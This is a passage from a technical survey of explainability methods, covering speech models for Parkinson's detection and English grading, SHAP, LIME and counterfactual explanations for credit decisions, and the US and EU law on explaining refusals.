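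Many newer speech models read the waveform directly, so there is no input spectrogram to highlight. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) converted each recording to a spectrogram and back to a waveform before the model read it, which let them compute gradients for the spectrogram cells. Their model, a Parkinson's detector built on the pretrained speech transformer HuBERT, was 81% accurate on recordings of 100 people, half of them patients.

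Mancini and colleagues concluded that the maps gave experts little information, although they were faithful by the usual measures. The detector became more confident on 79% of recordings when it received only the parts highlighted by integrated gradients. A second network, given only the maps, distinguished patients from healthy people with 89% accuracy, compared with 82% for a network trained on the original spectrograms, although both figures varied a lot between test groups. Different methods highlighted different areas, mostly at high frequencies.

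### Turning the map into sound

*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* describes L-MAC, which produces an explanation that people can hear. It trains a second network, the decoder, to read the classifier's activations and produce a mask $M$ with a value near 0 or 1 for each spectrogram cell. If $X$ is the spectrogram, $f$ the classifier and $y$ the class it chose, the decoder minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(M \odot X),\, y\big) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-M) \odot X),\, y\big) \;+\; R(M).$$

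The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the classifier confidently chooses $y$. The first term therefore favours masks that keep the evidence for $y$, the second favours masks that leave none in the rest of the spectrogram, and $R$ favours small masks. A spectrogram normally records only the strength of each frequency, not its phase (the timing of the wave), so the method uses the phase of the original recording to turn the masked spectrogram back into sound.

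The researchers tested L-MAC on a classifier of 50 everyday sounds. When they mixed two recordings, the classifier was more confident on the part L-MAC selected than on the full mixture in 61% of cases, compared with 14% for Grad-CAM and less than 1% for integrated gradients. L-MAC had an advantage because, unlike the other methods, it is trained to select parts on which the classifier is confident.

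L-MAC also passed the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues devised for images. Its maps changed as the researchers randomised the classifier's layers, while Grad-CAM's barely changed, even though Grad-CAM had passed this test on photographs. But L-MAC's decoder takes the classifier's activations as input, so randomising the classifier was almost certain to change L-MAC's maps.

Fifteen listeners rated explanations from L-MAC and an earlier listenable method, Listen-to-Interpret, on a scale from 0 to 100. L-MAC averaged 59 against 55 on the earlier method's demonstration recordings, and 64 against 51 on new mixtures. The listeners knew the predicted class and judged the audio quality and how well the sound matched that class, so their ratings measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful.

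A listenable map suits a recording of a dog barking over traffic, because the bark is a separate part of the sound. It is less suited to detecting Parkinson's disease from speech. If the voice is breathy throughout, the map has no separate part to pick out. Plantinga and colleagues point out that even if the map selects the pauses, it doesn't show whether their length, their number or the sounds within them mattered.

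### An autoencoder for 260 speakers

Plantinga and colleagues used recordings of 208 patients and 52 healthy people from the Quebec Parkinson Network. The speakers wore a headset microphone in a quiet room and described a picture in French or English. The researchers set aside 32 people for testing, with equal numbers of patients and healthy people, men and women, and native French and English speakers. Most of the patients in the test group had mild symptoms.

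The detector used Whisper Small, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, and left its parameters unchanged. Whisper turns a recording into a sequence of activations, one set for each short stretch of time. A small trained classifier averaged these activations, giving more weight to the stretches that mattered more, and predicted whether the speaker had the disease. The detector reached an F1 score of 81%. The same kind of classifier scored only 66% with standard voice measurements instead of Whisper's activations.

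Autoencoders for language models can learn millions of features from vast amounts of text. To make do with 260 people, Plantinga and colleagues placed theirs after the weighted average, so that it had to explain one activation per recording of up to 30 seconds. They also limited it to 64 learned features, because a larger set brought no benefit. Finally, they separated the decision to switch a feature on from the calculation of its strength. Leaving out a temperature setting, the features are

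$$z = (W_e h + b_e) \odot \sigma(W_m h + b_m),$$

where $h$ is the averaged activation and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The second factor is a mask. A feature with a strength of −3 and a mask value of 0.9 contributes −2.7, and with a mask value of 0.01 it almost disappears. Unlike in the usual autoencoder, a strength can be negative, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the mask. In the researchers' comparison, this version gave a better balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. Replacing the real activations with the reconstructed ones lowered the detector's F1 score by less than two percentage points.

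### Spectral flux and flatness

Plantinga and colleagues interpreted the 64 features by comparing them with 33 known properties of the recordings and speakers, including pitch, pauses, age and sex. They couldn't read the texts that activate each feature, as researchers do with language models, because this model's input is audio. The table shows the strongest matches. A positive number in the last column means that the feature is associated with a prediction of Parkinson's disease.

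| Learned feature | Best-matching property | Correlation with that property | Correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Spectral flux | 0.85 | −0.94 |
| 26 | Spectral flatness | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 6 | Harmonic-to-noise ratio | −0.68 | 0.79 |
| 13 | Language (French or English) | 0.74 | −0.24 |

Spectral flux measures how much the spectrum changes from one moment to the next. If $S_{t,f}$ is the strength of frequency $f$ at time $t$, and $A_t$ is the weight the detector gives to that time, the flux is

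$$\Phi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \frac{A_t}{F} \sum_{f} \big(S_{t+1,f} - S_{t,f}\big)^2.$$

If the strengths of two frequencies change from $(4, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$, the inner sum is $4 + 1 = 5$, and dividing by $F = 2$ gives 2.5. Crisp articulation produces high flux, and patients tend to articulate less distinctly. Spectral flatness is close to 0 for a pure tone and close to 1 for a hiss, so a breathy or raspy voice raises it. Both results agree with what doctors know about the disease.

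Flux and flatness may not be separate pieces of evidence, though. Features 61 and 26 both correlate so strongly with the prediction that the absolute correlation between them must be at least 0.84. Each could be little more than a copy of the detector's final score, in which case any property that differs between patients and healthy people would correlate with both. The evidence is also correlational. A stronger test would change the flux of a recording and check whether the prediction changed, as Becker and colleagues did with pitch.

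### Disease or recording conditions

The detector gave most weight to the quiet parts of the recordings, which contain weak speech or none. This surprised the researchers, but they cite earlier findings that pauses for breath and breathing patterns can reveal Parkinson's disease. The detector may also have been responding to background noise, which is more exposed in quiet stretches. A faint, steady hiss has low flux and high flatness, which the detector associates with the disease. If the patients' recordings contained slightly more hiss, the detector could have learned to recognise the recording conditions rather than the disease.

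Speech researchers have seen this happen. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reports on a model trained only on the speech of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. It could tell which group a person belonged to 83% of the time from the interviewer's voice alone, probably because of background noise. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions.)

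Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, looked for similar problems in five clinical speech datasets by training classifiers only on the silences. Results differed between the two Parkinson's disease datasets. With one set of acoustic measurements, the F1 score on the Spanish dataset was 0.71 for silences and 0.72 for full recordings, while on the English dataset it was 0.52 and 0.87. The English dataset has only 37 speakers, so each test covered seven or eight people. A good score on silences doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, because the silences can contain audible breathing.

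Plantinga and colleagues' data were not among the five, and their study had some protection against this problem. Everyone used the same recording setup, and the researchers added random background noise to most of the training data. None of the 64 features correlated strongly with age, sex or pauses. But the 33 properties did not include a direct measure of background noise, and training a classifier on the silences alone would be an obvious next check.

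The best evidence that the detector responds to the disease comes from brain scans. Spectral flux and feature 61 both correlated with the volume of the putamen, a region involved in controlling movement that can shrink early in Parkinson's disease, but not significantly with three neighbouring regions. If patients have both a smaller putamen and noisier recordings, putamen volume will correlate with room noise across the whole group, even though noise can't affect the size of a brain region. A correlation among the patients alone would be more convincing.

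### Concept vectors in a test of spoken English

Researchers who already know which concepts worry them can test for those directly. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) examines two models that grade spoken English. One uses BERT, a text model, and receives only a transcript. The other uses Whisper and also receives the audio. The main data came from a business English exam, with 1,657 speakers in the training set.

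For each concept, such as "female" or "native speaker of Dutch", they computed a concept activation vector in the same way as for images. They then computed a second vector from the learned features of a sparse autoencoder and translated it back into a direction among the original activations. They hoped that concepts which overlap in the raw activations would be easier to separate in the autoencoder's larger space.

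A grade is a number, not a class, so the TCAV score does not apply. Labroo and colleagues instead measured the angle between the concept vector $v_C$ and the gradient of the predicted grade $F$, averaged over $N$ speakers:

$$B_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \cos\big(v_C, \nabla F(h_i)\big)\Big)$$

A value of 1 means that moving towards the concept has no effect on the grade. A value below 1 means that the move raises the grade, and a value above 1 means that it lowers the grade. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the gradient, so the measure doesn't show how many marks the grade would change by.

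The table compares the two versions at BERT's last hidden layer, which has 20 activations, and at the input to Whisper's scoring layers, which has 2,048. A2, B1 and B2 are levels of English proficiency, which a fair grader should reward.

| Concept | BERT, raw | BERT, autoencoder | Whisper, raw | Whisper, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 or above | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| B1 or above | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
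| B2 or above | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Female | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Aged 30 or under | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Dutch | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gujarati | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The Whisper grader's raw activations contained far more personal information. A linear classifier could identify women from them with 85% accuracy, compared with 52% from BERT's last layer. Yet this information had almost no effect on Whisper's grades. The BERT grader strongly favoured the Dutch direction, even though it had no access to speakers' accents. This need not be unfair, because Dutch speakers in the data scored 0.82 points higher than the others on a six-point scale. Their concept vector may partly represent good English, just as the "red" vector in Nicolson and colleagues' experiment partly represented triangles.

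The autoencoder version separated the concepts better but usually made their influence look weaker. For Dutch speakers in BERT, it moved the value from 0.52 to 0.92, so an auditor using only the autoencoder would have missed most of the effect. It also weakened the apparent influence of level A2, which should affect the grade, so the autoencoder was probably losing real information. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately, whether or not the part it loses matters for the grade. Labroo and colleagues conclude that the raw activations are better for measuring bias.

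Even the better separation is hard to interpret, because the researchers report the accuracy of the raw concept classifiers on the same speakers they trained them on. With more activations than speakers, as in Whisper, an unconstrained linear classifier can separate almost any two groups. The researchers penalized large weights to limit this, but some of the advantage of larger activation spaces may still come from their size.

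### Stability and steering

If learned features are to serve as explanations, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find roughly the same ones. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 6,144 features on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. They counted two features as the same if both were active for more than half of the time that at least one was. For example, a feature active on frames 1 to 10 would match one active on frames 4 to 12, because they share 7 of 12 frames.

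According to the paper's summary, over 50% of features were stable across training runs. The detailed results cover only HuBERT and vary widely by layer. On recorded speech, 7% of features had a match in layer 1, 48% in layer 7, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. On everyday sounds, 30% had a match in layer 12.

Aparin and colleagues found individual features for laughter, whispering, and the start and end of speech. Accent was spread across many more features. The researchers had to remove about 2,000 of them before a classifier could no longer recognise it, perhaps because an accent combines many vowels, consonants and rhythms. Naming a few features would therefore leave out most of the evidence behind a prediction that depends on accent.

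They also used the features to correct a fault in Whisper, which sometimes transcribes speech when there is only noise. They found the 100 features that best predicted this mistake and shifted each one in the direction that made the mistake less likely. The share of noise recordings that Whisper mistook for speech fell from 37% to 11%, while its word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. When they made the shift three times as large, the false detections nearly vanished, but the word error rate rose to 98.4%. Some of the improvement may come from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, because inserting the autoencoder without shifting any features lowered the false detections on one of the three noise datasets from 51% to 36%.

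### Naming the features

Each feature still needs a label, and labelling thousands by ear takes too long. Aparin and colleagues had an audio captioning model describe the sounds that activated each feature, then had a language model summarise the captions. This worked for "birds chirping" and "ringing alarms", but it labelled a feature that responds to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". The captioning model was trained mainly on music and everyday sounds, so it missed the phonetic detail.

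Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, improved the choice of clips for a similar procedure. They studied Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, and ranked clips for each feature by

$$r = \mu \cdot c,$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's average activation over the clip and $c$ is the share of the clip in which it is active. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 for a quarter of one clip and 1.5 throughout another. The averages are 2 and 1.5, but the scores are 0.5 and 1.5, so the second clip ranks higher. This avoids clips in which the feature responds to a brief, unrepresentative moment, though it could work against features for short sounds such as "ba". One model captioned the top four clips and another summarised what the captions had in common.

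Faisal and colleagues checked the labels in three ways:

- Experts listened to the top clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts and rated the labels. The average was 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for labels of the model's original activations.
- The researchers compared the labels with the human-written categories of a sound collection. The F1 score was 0.60, compared with 0.42 when they chose clips by average activation alone.
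- They changed the features for particular emotions and genders to see whether the model's answers followed. Its answer changed from "neutral" to "happy" in 75% of cases and from "happy" to "angry" in 47%.

The experts rated the labels highly, but they heard the same kind of clips that had been used to produce the labels. They could therefore confirm that a label fitted a feature's best examples, but not that the feature stayed inactive for other sounds or responded to every sound the label covers. The third test is stronger because it shows that the features affect the model's answers, but it covered only a few concepts.

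Measurements can replace names where a suitable scale exists, as they did in the Parkinson's study. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to read pitch, loudness and timbre from the learned features of music models. The classifiers identified the right pitch out of 66 options 75% to 87% of the time. The researchers reduced timbre to the centre of mass of the frequencies, and accuracy was at most 46% with only 20 options. Like TCAV, this approach finds only properties that researchers choose to measure, and Plantinga and colleagues warn that checking too many will produce matches by chance.

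## Tables: giving the reasons for a credit decision

When a bank refuses a loan based on a model's output, the applicant usually has a legal right to know why. Feature attribution suits tables because their columns already have names, unlike the learned features of a speech model. It also suits applicants, who want to know which facts about them counted.

### The legal duty to explain

In the United States, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender must state the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes this rule, part of Regulation B, as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*.

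The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that looks odd to the applicant, such as "age of automobile". But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

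A 2022 CFPB circular on AI applied the same duties to "black-box" models, including those that lenders don't fully understand, according to the law firm Venable (2023). A 2023 circular warned lenders not to pick reasons from the CFPB's sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate or too general, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

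The withdrawal did not repeal the rule. Regulation B changed in July 2026, but none of the three main changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notice. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results.

Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show refused customers all the data the AI used and let them correct errors, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

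In the European Union, the leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22. The Court of Justice ruled that people refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to the customer suggested very good credit, and its only explanation was that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting".

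The Court decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain its model even if the model is complex. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court also suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, which is a different kind of explanation from the American list of reasons.

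### Dividing a prediction among the columns

Columns often act together, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing their joint effect. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods for tables, takes its rule from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 asked how the members of a team should share what they earn together. For a model with $n$ columns, let $N$ be the set of all columns and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the columns in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of column $i$ is

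$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what column $i$ adds once the columns in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those columns come before $i$. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the full prediction and the starting point. This is the property that integrated gradients calls completeness.
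- Symmetry: two columns that always add the same amount receive the same value.
- Null player: a column that never adds anything receives zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

Suppose a lender's model approves applicants with a score of at least 50. A reference applicant with a typical income, little debt and no missed payments scores 70. The model subtracts 10 points for a low income, 4 for high debt and 14 for missed payments. It subtracts another 12 if the applicant has both a low income and high debt. An applicant with all three problems scores 30, and the lender refuses the loan.

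To find the Shapley values, we start from the reference applicant and switch the columns to the refused applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payments | −10 | −16 | −14 |
| Income, missed payments, debt | −10 | −16 | −14 |
| Debt, income, missed payments | −22 | −4 | −14 |
| Debt, missed payments, income | −22 | −4 | −14 |
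| Missed payments, income, debt | −10 | −16 | −14 |
| Missed payments, debt, income | −22 | −4 | −14 |
| **Average** | **−16** | **−10** | **−14** |

The averages add up to −40, the difference between 30 and 70. The extra 12-point penalty is assigned to whichever of income and debt comes later in the order, so on average each gets half. The lender's notice would list income first, then missed payments, then debt.

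### SHAP and LIME

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It usually replaces the single reference applicant with a group and averages over the group's members. The number of subsets of columns doubles with each extra column, so 20 columns have more than a million subsets. For most models, SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

Tree ensembles, the usual models for tables, allow an exact shortcut. At each split in a decision tree, a known column sends the applicant down one branch. If the column is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. Instead of repeating this for every subset, it sends all the subsets down the tree together and keeps track of how many of each size reach each leaf. The running time then grows in proportion to

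$$T L D^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the maximum depth. The result for the whole ensemble is the sum of the results for its trees, by the additivity axiom.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. For a table, it typically makes many altered copies of the applicant's row by adding random noise to the columns, and asks the model to score each copy. It then looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

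$$\sum_{x'} \big[f(x') - g(x')\big]^2\, \pi_x(x') + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the lender's model, and $\pi_x(x')$ gives more weight to copies $x'$ that are close to the applicant $x$. The term $\Omega$ penalises using many columns. The weights in $g$ are the explanation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) points out that the general-purpose version of SHAP solves a problem of the same form. LIME's designers chose its weights and penalty by rule of thumb, while SHAP's follow from the axioms.

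### Two ways to remove a column

The axioms don't define $v(S)$, because they don't settle what it means for a column to be unknown. There are two common definitions:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The interventional version keeps the applicant's values $x_S$ for the known columns and fills in the others, $X_{\bar S}$, from the reference group, ignoring any link between the known columns and the others. The conditional version averages only over people who share the applicant's known values.

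Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1$, so it ignores the second column, but $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Both columns have a mean of 0, and the applicant has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. With nothing known, both versions give 0. They also agree once $x_1$ is known, when the output is 1. They differ when only $x_2$ is known:

- Interventional: the first column still averages 0, so the output is 0. The first column adds 1 in both orders and the second adds nothing, so the values are (1, 0).
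- Conditional: anyone with $x_2 = 1$ also has $x_1 = 1$, so the output is 1. Whichever column comes first takes all the credit, so the values are (0.5, 0.5).

Interventional values show which columns the model uses, while conditional values show which columns carry information about its prediction. Chen, Janizek and colleagues described this in 2020 as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, and used credit risk as an example where the first is preferable. American law also supports using interventional values, because a lender may give only factors that it scored as reasons, and conditional values could highlight a column that the model never uses.

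Conditional values can still be useful to an auditor. If a model doesn't use gender but its other columns largely reveal it, the conditional value for gender can be large even though the interventional value is zero. Conditional values are harder to compute, though, because they require estimating how all the columns depend on one another. The tree algorithm described above compromises by estimating the averages from the training rows in each branch, which generally matches neither definition exactly.

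The interventional version also has a close link to American practice. Many traditional credit scores simply add up points for each column, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. For such a model, the interventional Shapley value is

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big],$$

which is how far the applicant's points fall below the group's average for that column. The CFPB commentary accepts almost exactly this as a way to choose the reasons. The lender may compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

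The commentary lets a lender compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who barely passed, and the choice can change the main reason. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence. If all applicants average 35 and 18, the shortfalls are 15 and 8, so income comes first. If those who barely passed average 28 and 22, the shortfalls are 8 and 12, so length of residence comes first.

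### A biased model that hides from the test

Filling in columns independently produces unrealistic rows, such as the 19-year-old with 20 years in their current job. Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could exploit this. They used data on 1,000 German loan applicants and built a model that judged people purely by gender. They then trained a second classifier, a random forest of 100 trees, to distinguish real applicants from the altered rows that LIME or SHAP generates. The deployed model combined the two:

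$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real applicant} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the sexist model and $\psi$ is a harmless one that uses only the loan payments as a percentage of income. Decisions about real applicants come from $f$, while the explanation method mostly receives outputs from $\psi$.

The researchers tested the attack on the 10% of applicants they had held back. LIME ranked the harmless column as the most important for 91% of them, although the combined model always made the same decision as the sexist one. The version built to defeat SHAP moved gender out of first place for 85% of applicants, but it matched the sexist model's decisions for only 80%, so it applied the bias less consistently. In one example from records of criminal defendants, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0.

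The attack on LIME did not work against SHAP. SHAP was harder to fool partly because its scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread the scores over several columns. Both attacks depend on recognising the altered rows, so one defence is to generate more realistic rows. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another.

The experiment shows that a regulator shouldn't accept SHAP scores as proof of fairness from a lender that controls the model. Defenders of SHAP can fairly reply that this is fraud, which an honest lender wouldn't commit by accident. A regulator could also test for it without any attribution method. Comparing approval rates for men and women would expose this model, and changing only the gender on real applications should too, since the altered rows would be hard to tell from real ones.

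### Explanations that disagree

Honest lenders have a different problem, which is that reasonable methods give different reasons. The worked example has at least three defensible rankings:

| Method | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost when only this column changes from the reference applicant | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Shapley value | 16 | 10 | 14 |
| Points gained if only this column improves for the refused applicant | 22 | 16 | 14 |

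Missed payments come first, second or last, depending on the method, even though the model treats them the same way throughout.

Krishna, Han and colleagues studied such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists, and 84% had encountered disagreements between explanations in their work. The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on several kinds of data, including the German loan table. Their simplest measure is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common:

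$$\frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

If two explanation methods each list four reasons and share three columns, their agreement is 0.75. Stricter measures also require the shared columns to have the same rank or sign. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners had no principled way to choose between them, so they relied on rules of thumb.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Each row in the table above correctly answers its own question, and a lender that decides on the question and the reference group before choosing a method removes much of the conflict. But Krishna and colleagues' interviews suggest that people often choose a method without doing this.

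A single method can also rank columns differently after the lender retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of columns can be faithful, stable and complete when columns are strongly correlated. If income and savings carry nearly the same information, one version of the model may rely more on income and an equally accurate version more on savings. A faithful ranking must then put a different column first for each version, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two columns unranked, which makes it incomplete.

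The size of the problem depends on the model. For boosted trees, which add trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, the paper derives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the two columns' scores, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one column would score about five times as much as its near-duplicate, before the paper's empirical correction. For the lasso, a linear model that tends to drop redundant columns, the ratio is infinite.

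Legally, it seems that the notice only has to explain the model that made the decision, not others the lender might have trained, since the applicant is entitled to the factors the lender actually scored. But an applicant who is given income as the reason in March and savings in June, with the same finances, has learned little about their own credit.

### When the scores are no better than guessing

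People who receive a list of reasons are likely to treat it as advice. The CFPB encouraged this in *Circular 2023-03* (2023), its withdrawn guidance on checklists, by describing the notices as a way for consumers to learn how to improve their credit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that attribution scores can be useless for this purpose.

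Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its columns, each column's score depends only on its own function. Suppose a user looks at the score for income and guesses whether the model's output would rise or fall if income rose slightly. Let $p_{\text{up}}$ be the user's chance of being right in the worst case among models where the output rises, and $p_{\text{down}}$ the same for models where it falls. Then

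$$p_{\text{up}} + p_{\text{down}} \le 1.$$

A coin flip gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better result than a coin.

A model with one column shows why. Suppose the chance of approval is 20% at the reference income of €20,000 and 50% at the applicant's income of €40,000. Completeness then requires the score for income to be 30 percentage points. That score is the same whether the chance keeps rising beyond €40,000 or has already started to fall, perhaps because few higher earners in the training data applied for this kind of loan. A pay rise would help the applicant only in the first case. The proof generalises this by changing the model far from the applicant, which can give the score any value without affecting how the model behaves near the applicant.

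The theorem applies to classes of models flexible enough for such changes, including ordinary neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. Boosted trees don't meet its exact assumptions because their outputs change in steps, but the income example would work for them too.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which real training may not produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on standard datasets of tables and images. They trained ten networks per dataset and compared the scores for 20 examples with what happened when they moved each input feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on whether to increase or decrease a feature. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but no method did well on images.

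A better defence is that Shapley values divide up the difference between this applicant and a reference group, a comparison close to what American law requires. They were never meant to predict the effect of a change. In the worked example, the notice correctly lists missed payments above debt, even though paying off the debt would gain 16 points and clearing the missed payments only 14. The scores mislead when someone uses them as advice. For advice, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again.

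### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that lenders and courts should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, while any simpler explanation must be wrong for some people. Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate when a table's columns are meaningful. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

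The explainable boosting machine is a popular model of this kind. It predicts with a sum of separate functions:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

The training algorithm cycles through the columns and improves each function $f_j$ a little at a time with small trees that use only that column. It then adds a limited number of functions $f_{jk}$ for pairs of columns. The lender can plot each $f_j$ as a curve and each $f_{jk}$ as a heat map. For classification, the sum is on a logarithmic scale, and the model converts it to a probability.

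The model in the worked example already has this form, with a constant of 70, three functions for single columns and one for income and debt together. A lender could report the pair directly, as "high debt for your income", instead of dividing its 12 points between two reasons. The lender can also read the points from the curves, so it doesn't need to estimate what the model would do with missing columns. The lender still has to choose a reference group before it can call a number of points low.

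Recent evidence mostly supports Rudin on accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The best readable model may still be less accurate on some tables, and a lender with millions of customers may care about even a very small difference.

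Readable models also don't solve every problem above. If income and savings are nearly interchangeable, retraining can shift points from one curve to the other, just as it shifts Shapley values. A model with hundreds of curves is hard to take in. A curve can also be easy to read but unfair, for instance by penalising a postcode where mostly one ethnic group lives. An auditor can at least see that curve, whereas the auditor of Slack and colleagues' model saw a false one.

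### The change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have led to approval, for example "if your income had been $15,000 higher, we would have approved the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this in 2017 as an explanation that does not require opening the model. A program searches for an altered applicant $x'$ who is as close as possible to the real one, $x$, but gets the desired output $y'$:

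$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Increasing $\lambda$ pushes the output closer to $y'$. The distance $d$ divides each change by the column's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ, so that changes in dollars and in missed payments are comparable.

In the worked example, raising only income to the reference level gives a score of 52, which passes. Fixing only the debt gives 46 and fixing only the missed payments gives 44, but fixing both gives 60. Suppose income must rise by $15,000 and its typical deviation is $10,000, for a distance of 1.5. Suppose also that fixing both debt and missed payments means cutting debt by $8,000, with a typical deviation of $4,000, and removing two missed payments, with a typical deviation of one. That distance is 2 + 2 = 4, so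 the program would recommend raising income, which is the smaller change.

This kind of explanation fits the Court of Justice of the European Union's suggestion about different data. It also follows Bilodeau and colleagues' advice, since the program checks every proposed change by running the model. It is less suited to an American notice. The higher income is enough by itself, but a notice that mentioned only income would omit missed payments, which lowered the applicant's score by 14 points and may well count as a principal reason.

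The mathematically closest change may also be bad advice. An applicant can't undo missed payments and may have no way to earn $15,000 more, so a useful program has to exclude impossible changes and offer several alternatives. Columns can also depend on each other in ways the distance formula ignores. If the applicant changes jobs to earn more, "years in current job" falls to zero, and the model may reject the application again.

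## Tables: circuit analysis of models that learn from a table in one pass

A lender usually trains a credit model on its own past customers. A tabular foundation model makes this step unnecessary. It is a transformer already trained on a very large number of artificial tables. Given a new table where some rows have a label, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", it predicts the labels of the other rows in a single pass, without changing its parameters.

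SHAP scores don't show how such a model learned from the labelled rows. Circuit analysis might, because it suits transformers.

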